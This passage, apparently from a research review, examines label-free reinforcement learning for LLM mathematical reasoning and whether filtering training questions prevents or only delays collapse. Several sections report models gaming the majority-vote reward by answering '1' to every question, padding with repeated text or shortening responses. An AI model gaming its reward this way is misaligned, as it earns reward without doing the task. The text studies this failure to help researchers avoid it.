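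A test on loan applications is more informative because it includes a run on the labelled data alone. The task was to predict a customer's credit limit from 500 labelled examples, with 1,000 unlabelled ones also available. Yang and colleagues set the score from the labelled examples at 100. Adding all the unlabelled examples, with rewards from either majority votes or low entropy, lowered the score to 97. Adding only the examples that passed a filter raised it from 100 to 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin. These results come from a single business case, and Yang and colleagues withheld the absolute scores.

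#### Which labels to buy

Labels are worth more on some questions than on others. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update. If A* is the list of advantages under the correct answer and Â the list under the vote, the value is the distance between them:

corrective advantage gap = √( Σ (A*_i − Â_i)² )

The gap is 0 if the vote is right, because the label would change nothing. In the group of sixteen, it is about 7.0, close to the maximum of 8. In the example with scattered answers, where only one rollout was correct, it is about 6.0. If no rollout is correct, the gap is 4, because the label can cancel the harmful update but there is no correct answer to reinforce. Labels are therefore most valuable where the vote is wrong but the model can already produce the correct answer.

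Nobody can calculate the gap without knowing the answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate it from hidden states, response lengths and the spread of answers. Their method, CARE, keeps the questions whose votes look most reliable, gets labels for the unreliable ones with the largest expected gap, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently improved on TTRL and came much closer to matching full supervision. Labeling randomly chosen questions was much less effective.

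PivotTrace, another method tested in *DE-Venus*, drops questions for the opposite reason, that the model has probably mastered them. It estimates the model's uncertainty from attention patterns in its reasoning and checks the estimate against a small labelled sample. It then trains on votes for the questions of medium difficulty and obtains labels for the hardest. With labels for 29.3% of the questions, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.9% on the six mathematics tests when trained on every question and 49.5% when PivotTrace dropped the easiest 42.1%. Training with labels for all the questions gave 49.2%. Dropping the easiest questions did not lower the average here, presumably because the model had little left to learn from them.

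CARE and PivotTrace both use their labels on questions that are difficult for the model. In expert fields, these may also be the most expensive questions to label, and for tasks that people cannot check, no one can provide labels.

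## Whether selection prevents training collapse or delays it

A filter can raise accuracy at a run's best checkpoint without preventing the policy from collapsing later. Two groups that trained for longer without a filter saw accuracy rise and then fall, and one of them concludes that every self-generated reward eventually fails this way. A third group combined selection with a second policy and reports steady improvement up to a million training samples.

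### Self-rewarded training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote rewards, a method they call self-rewarded training (SRT). SRT is almost the same as TTRL, but they used it mainly on large training sets and tested the model on other questions. At each step they sampled 32 rollouts from the policy for each of 16 questions and used all 32 in both the majority vote and the update. They used RLOO instead of GRPO for the update.

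At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the untrained model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. SRT matched training with the answer key when the training questions came from MATH (12,000 problems) or from AIME papers before 2024 (919 problems). On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with the answer key, and then fell while that run kept improving.

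One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the peak came before the model had seen every question once. By step 1,200 it answered 1 to every question, usually with a few unrelated words. For example, its whole response to a problem about perfect squares was the word "espionage" and the answer 1. The same model also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice as large, collapsed on DAPO too.

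### Why a constant answer wins

The majority-vote reward, averaged over a group of sampled answers, equals the winning answer's share of the votes. A policy that answers 1 to every question therefore earns the same maximum reward as a policy that always answers correctly. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to end with the policy giving one constant answer when that is easier to learn than the task.

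Collapse probably happens more easily on hard questions. When a model's answers are scattered, a common small number can win with only a few votes. The update then makes that number more likely on other questions too, because they share the same parameters, and it starts to win there as well. Once all the rollouts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't reverse the collapse.

Vote-based selection can't help at that point either, since a unanimous wrong answer passes any minimum threshold. Rejecting questions with unanimous answers, as DiagEvo's upper limit does, only discards updates that were already zero. Selection therefore has to act before the constant answer becomes unanimous.

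SRT penalized divergence from the untrained model, but with a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, raising the average reward from 0.5 to 1 would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 500, and a response of a few tokens probably diverges far less. The divergence was more useful as a warning, because it jumped just as accuracy began to fall and a developer can measure it without an answer key, as with TTRL-Guard's flip rate.

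### Three remedies

Shafayat and colleagues first tried stopping early. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to choose when to stop. Stopping early keeps the gains but cannot raise the peak, which on DAPO was well below the accuracy reached by training with the answer key.

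The next remedy had the untrained model vote once on every question and kept those labels throughout training. A model that answers 1 to everything is then rewarded only on questions where the untrained model's majority answer was 1. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT. At least for this model and dataset, this weakens Zuo and colleagues' argument that TTRL benefits from repeating the vote as the model improves.

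The result seems to contradict an experiment by He and colleagues in which accuracy fell to zero with fixed labels, but that experiment also fixed the rollouts. Every update therefore used responses that the policy had written before the first update. With SRT's frozen labels, the policy kept writing new responses, so each update reflected the policy's current behavior.

Yu and colleagues had a similar result with RESTRAIN, where training collapsed when they based the question weights on the current policy instead of the untrained model. In both cases, training was more stable when the policy could not change the standard used to judge it. Most vote thresholds lack this protection because they use the current policy's votes.

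The last remedy is to select which questions to train on. Shafayat and colleagues trained on one third of DAPO's questions, those on which the untrained model's answers agreed most often. They also tried the third that the model answered correctly most often, which requires the answer key to identify. Neither run collapsed in three passes, and both came close to the accuracy of training on all of DAPO with the answer key. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same two subsets was also stable, although the questions had been chosen using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses.

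Three passes through a third of the data take about as many steps as one pass through all of it. The filter therefore kept training stable for roughly 1,090 steps, about twice as long as the unfiltered run took to peak. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that training could still collapse if it ran longer.

The training curves suggest why collapse didn't come sooner. On the easy questions (those chosen by correctness), the average reward quickly approached 1 and then settled at about 0.9, which left the policy with little to learn from. The filter may have delayed collapse largely by making the updates smaller. A run on all the questions with a lower learning rate would help test this.

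### Five rewards that rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of five rewards: the majority vote, self-certainty, negative token entropy, the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and the probability of the whole response. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the size of each update and the KL penalty. They report that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward, and that training collapsed at roughly 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

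The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards based on token entropy and average log-probability led the model to pad its responses with repeated text, since repeated tokens are easy to predict and improve the average. Training with majority voting or self-certainty degraded more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

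The evidence for inevitable collapse is weakest for self-certainty. With that reward, performance stayed steady at 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per question, though it hardly improved. He et al. also report that a KL penalty does not prevent collapse, except with self-certainty. With majority voting, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

They conclude that a model's existing knowledge, rather than engineering choices, determines when it collapses, but in their own results engineering choices affected the timing a good deal. With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with four or eight lasted the whole pass of about 270 steps. This fits the earlier argument that more rollouts make a wrong update more consistent.

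Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, or 1,280 updates. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of how far a run has gone.

### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training the same model on random subsets of DAPO with 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run used majority voting and lasted 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, all the runs with 512 questions collapsed and none with 32 did. The threshold for this model lies between 128 and 512 questions, but it could well move with a longer run.

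The stable runs also repeated their questions the most. In 600 steps, the model saw each question in the 32-question set 600 times, but saw most questions in the 16,384-question set only once. He et al. suggest that the model memorised an answer to each question in the small sets without changing how it responded to others. They argue that memorising is harder with a large set, so the updates change the model's general behaviour. They support this with the KL divergence from the original model, which reached 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

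This evidence is suggestive at best. The divergence was measured on the training questions, so it does not directly show how much the model changed elsewhere. A factor of two is also a small difference between a healthy run and a collapsed one.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, based on training with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Because its rollouts then agreed, the advantages were zero, and training effectively stopped before the model could learn to give the same answer to every problem. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the model to become more consistent.

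Both mechanisms could operate, but they lead to different advice about selection. A filter protects training by keeping very few questions if their number is what matters, but it can keep thousands with strong votes if what matters is the supply of disagreement. The easiest third of DAPO favours the second view, because it contains about 5,800 questions, over ten times the size at which random subsets collapsed. This is only weak evidence because the comparison is between different models.

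Small sets are useful for test-time training, where the aim is to do well on a particular group of questions. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without collapse, and accuracy also rose on AIME 2024. But a limit of a few hundred questions would prevent a developer from continuing to improve a model by adding unlabelled data.

### Collapse as a measure of the model

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key. They define the model collapse step as the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from the answer key. They argue that a model that collapses later should gain more because its confidence is better aligned with correctness. They compared this measure with the gap between a model's pass@256 and pass@1, which measures how many problems the model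 can solve occasionally but not reliably. The table gives both measures and the gain in AIME 2024 accuracy after training with the answer key.

| Model | Collapse step | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) | Gain with answer key (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 34 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
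| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 36.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 56.7 | 17.1 |

Ranking the models by the step at which they collapse gives almost the same order as ranking them by their gains. The rank correlation is 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the pass@256 gap. Finding the collapse step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, while the full training runs took 6.66 billion.

Seven models are too few to prove much, and the two that collapsed first are also the only two from outside the Qwen family. Two of the models also reversed their order from the table in another comparison by He and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's votes became unanimous by step 180 while those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed divided. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no answer key, but their definition requires one because it counts how many rewards are correct. A developer without labels would have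 to use a substitute, such as the step at which nearly all votes become unanimous.

The measure suggests how much time a filter has to work. A vote threshold that needs 100 steps to show a benefit might help Qwen3-8B-Base but would come too late for Llama 3.1 8B. Results from Qwen may also not generalise, since a filter may appear to prevent collapse just because it was tested on a model that collapses late.

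### Scaling to a million samples

Tan and colleagues provide the main evidence for prevention. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLER, which pools the votes of two policies and drops some rollouts. They increased the unlabelled data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples, adding problems from the Big-Math collection when DAPO ran out. Average accuracy on their six mathematics benchmarks rose smoothly over the whole range, while the single-policy rewards gave less stable results.

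RLER was also steadier within a run. Tan and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across the best checkpoint and the five checkpoints on each side of it. On DAPO at their usual sampling temperature, the variance was 32.1 with a plain majority vote and 2.1 with RLER (standard deviations of about 5.7 and 1.4 percentage points). A developer who stopped a few checkpoints too late would therefore lose much less accuracy with RLER. The difference was much smaller with Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems at the same temperature, where the variance was 3.4 with a majority vote and 2.5 with RLER.

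The two policies differed more at the end of training on DAPO than at the start. A measure of the distance between their answer distributions rose from 0.014 to 0.079 over the first 40% of the run, and was still 0.068 at the end. But the benefit of pooling their votes had shrunk by then. If it kept shrinking in a longer run, RLER would behave more and more like an ordinary majority vote.

It is unclear how much training a million samples represents. Tan and colleagues describe the figure as the size of the training set, which suggests that each sample is a question. But Big-Math has only about 250,000 problems, so the figure must either include repeated questions or refer to something else. If it refers to rollouts, at RLER's usual sixteen per question, the largest run covered 64,000 questions, about as many as He and colleagues had used by step 1,000, when their most stable runs collapsed.

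### Whether the results conflict

The table compares the main runs by the number of questions drawn during training, counting repeats.

| Run | Selection | Questions drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT, all of DAPO | None | 19,200 | Collapsed |
| SRT, easiest third of DAPO | Questions with the strongest votes | About 17,400 | Stable |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | None | About 64,000 | Collapsed |
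| He and colleagues, 32 or 128 questions | None (random subset) | 19,200 | Stable |
| He and colleagues, 512 or more questions | None (random subset) | 19,200 | Collapsed |
| RLER, largest dataset | Some rollouts dropped, two policies | 64,000 or 1,024,000 | Stable |

The observations are compatible. He et al. varied the reward, the settings, the model and the amount of data, but every reward came from a single policy and no run filtered its votes. They did not test SCRL, SCOPE, RESTRAIN, RLER or Co-rewarding, though they list Co-rewarding among the existing methods. Tan et al. varied the amount of data and used a larger model that specialises in mathematics.

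RLER's results conflict with He and colleagues' broader conclusion that methods of this kind differ only in when they collapse. Their sharpening theorem does not settle the matter, because it covers a single policy that learns from its own votes. RLER would be a strong counterexample if it trained on a million questions without collapse, but if it trained on 64,000, training may have ended before collapse could occur.

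Training that stays stable on one dataset may collapse on another, so such results call for caution. When Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on MATH, the accuracy of the votes fell sharply with plain majority voting but stayed stable with Co-rewarding-I, which takes its labels from paraphrased questions. Training with Co-rewarding-I still collapsed on DAPO-14k.

RLER's success would also be weak evidence for selection, because its scaling runs combined rollout selection with pooled votes, a softer reward and model merging. In the arithmetic experiment, pooling the votes contributed far more than selection, so the second policy is the more likely source of the stability. The run on the easiest third of DAPO is better evidence for selection because only the choice of questions changed, but it was too short to show whether selection prevents collapse or delays it.

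### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would train one model on one large pool of questions, such as DAPO and Big-Math together, and change only the rule. It would need at least these runs:

- a plain majority vote
- a single policy with a vote threshold
- RLER, with and without its selection step
- labels frozen from the untrained model

The runs should use a few random seeds and the same number of rollouts per question, and each should last several times longer than training with the plain vote takes to collapse. The researchers would use the answer key only to measure accuracy. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, such as Llama, which collapses early, so any difference would appear much sooner.

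The researchers should also compare the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model, measured on questions outside the training set. Comparing them only by number of steps would be misleading, because a filter that discards half of the questions or weakens the updates slows every change in the policy, including the harmful ones. If a filter only delays collapse, accuracy should fall at about the same divergence as with the plain vote, but after more steps. If it prevents collapse, the policy should stay accurate at divergences where the plain vote has already failed, or stop diverging while accuracy holds. Comparing RLER with and without selection would show whether any benefit comes from the selection rule or the second policy.
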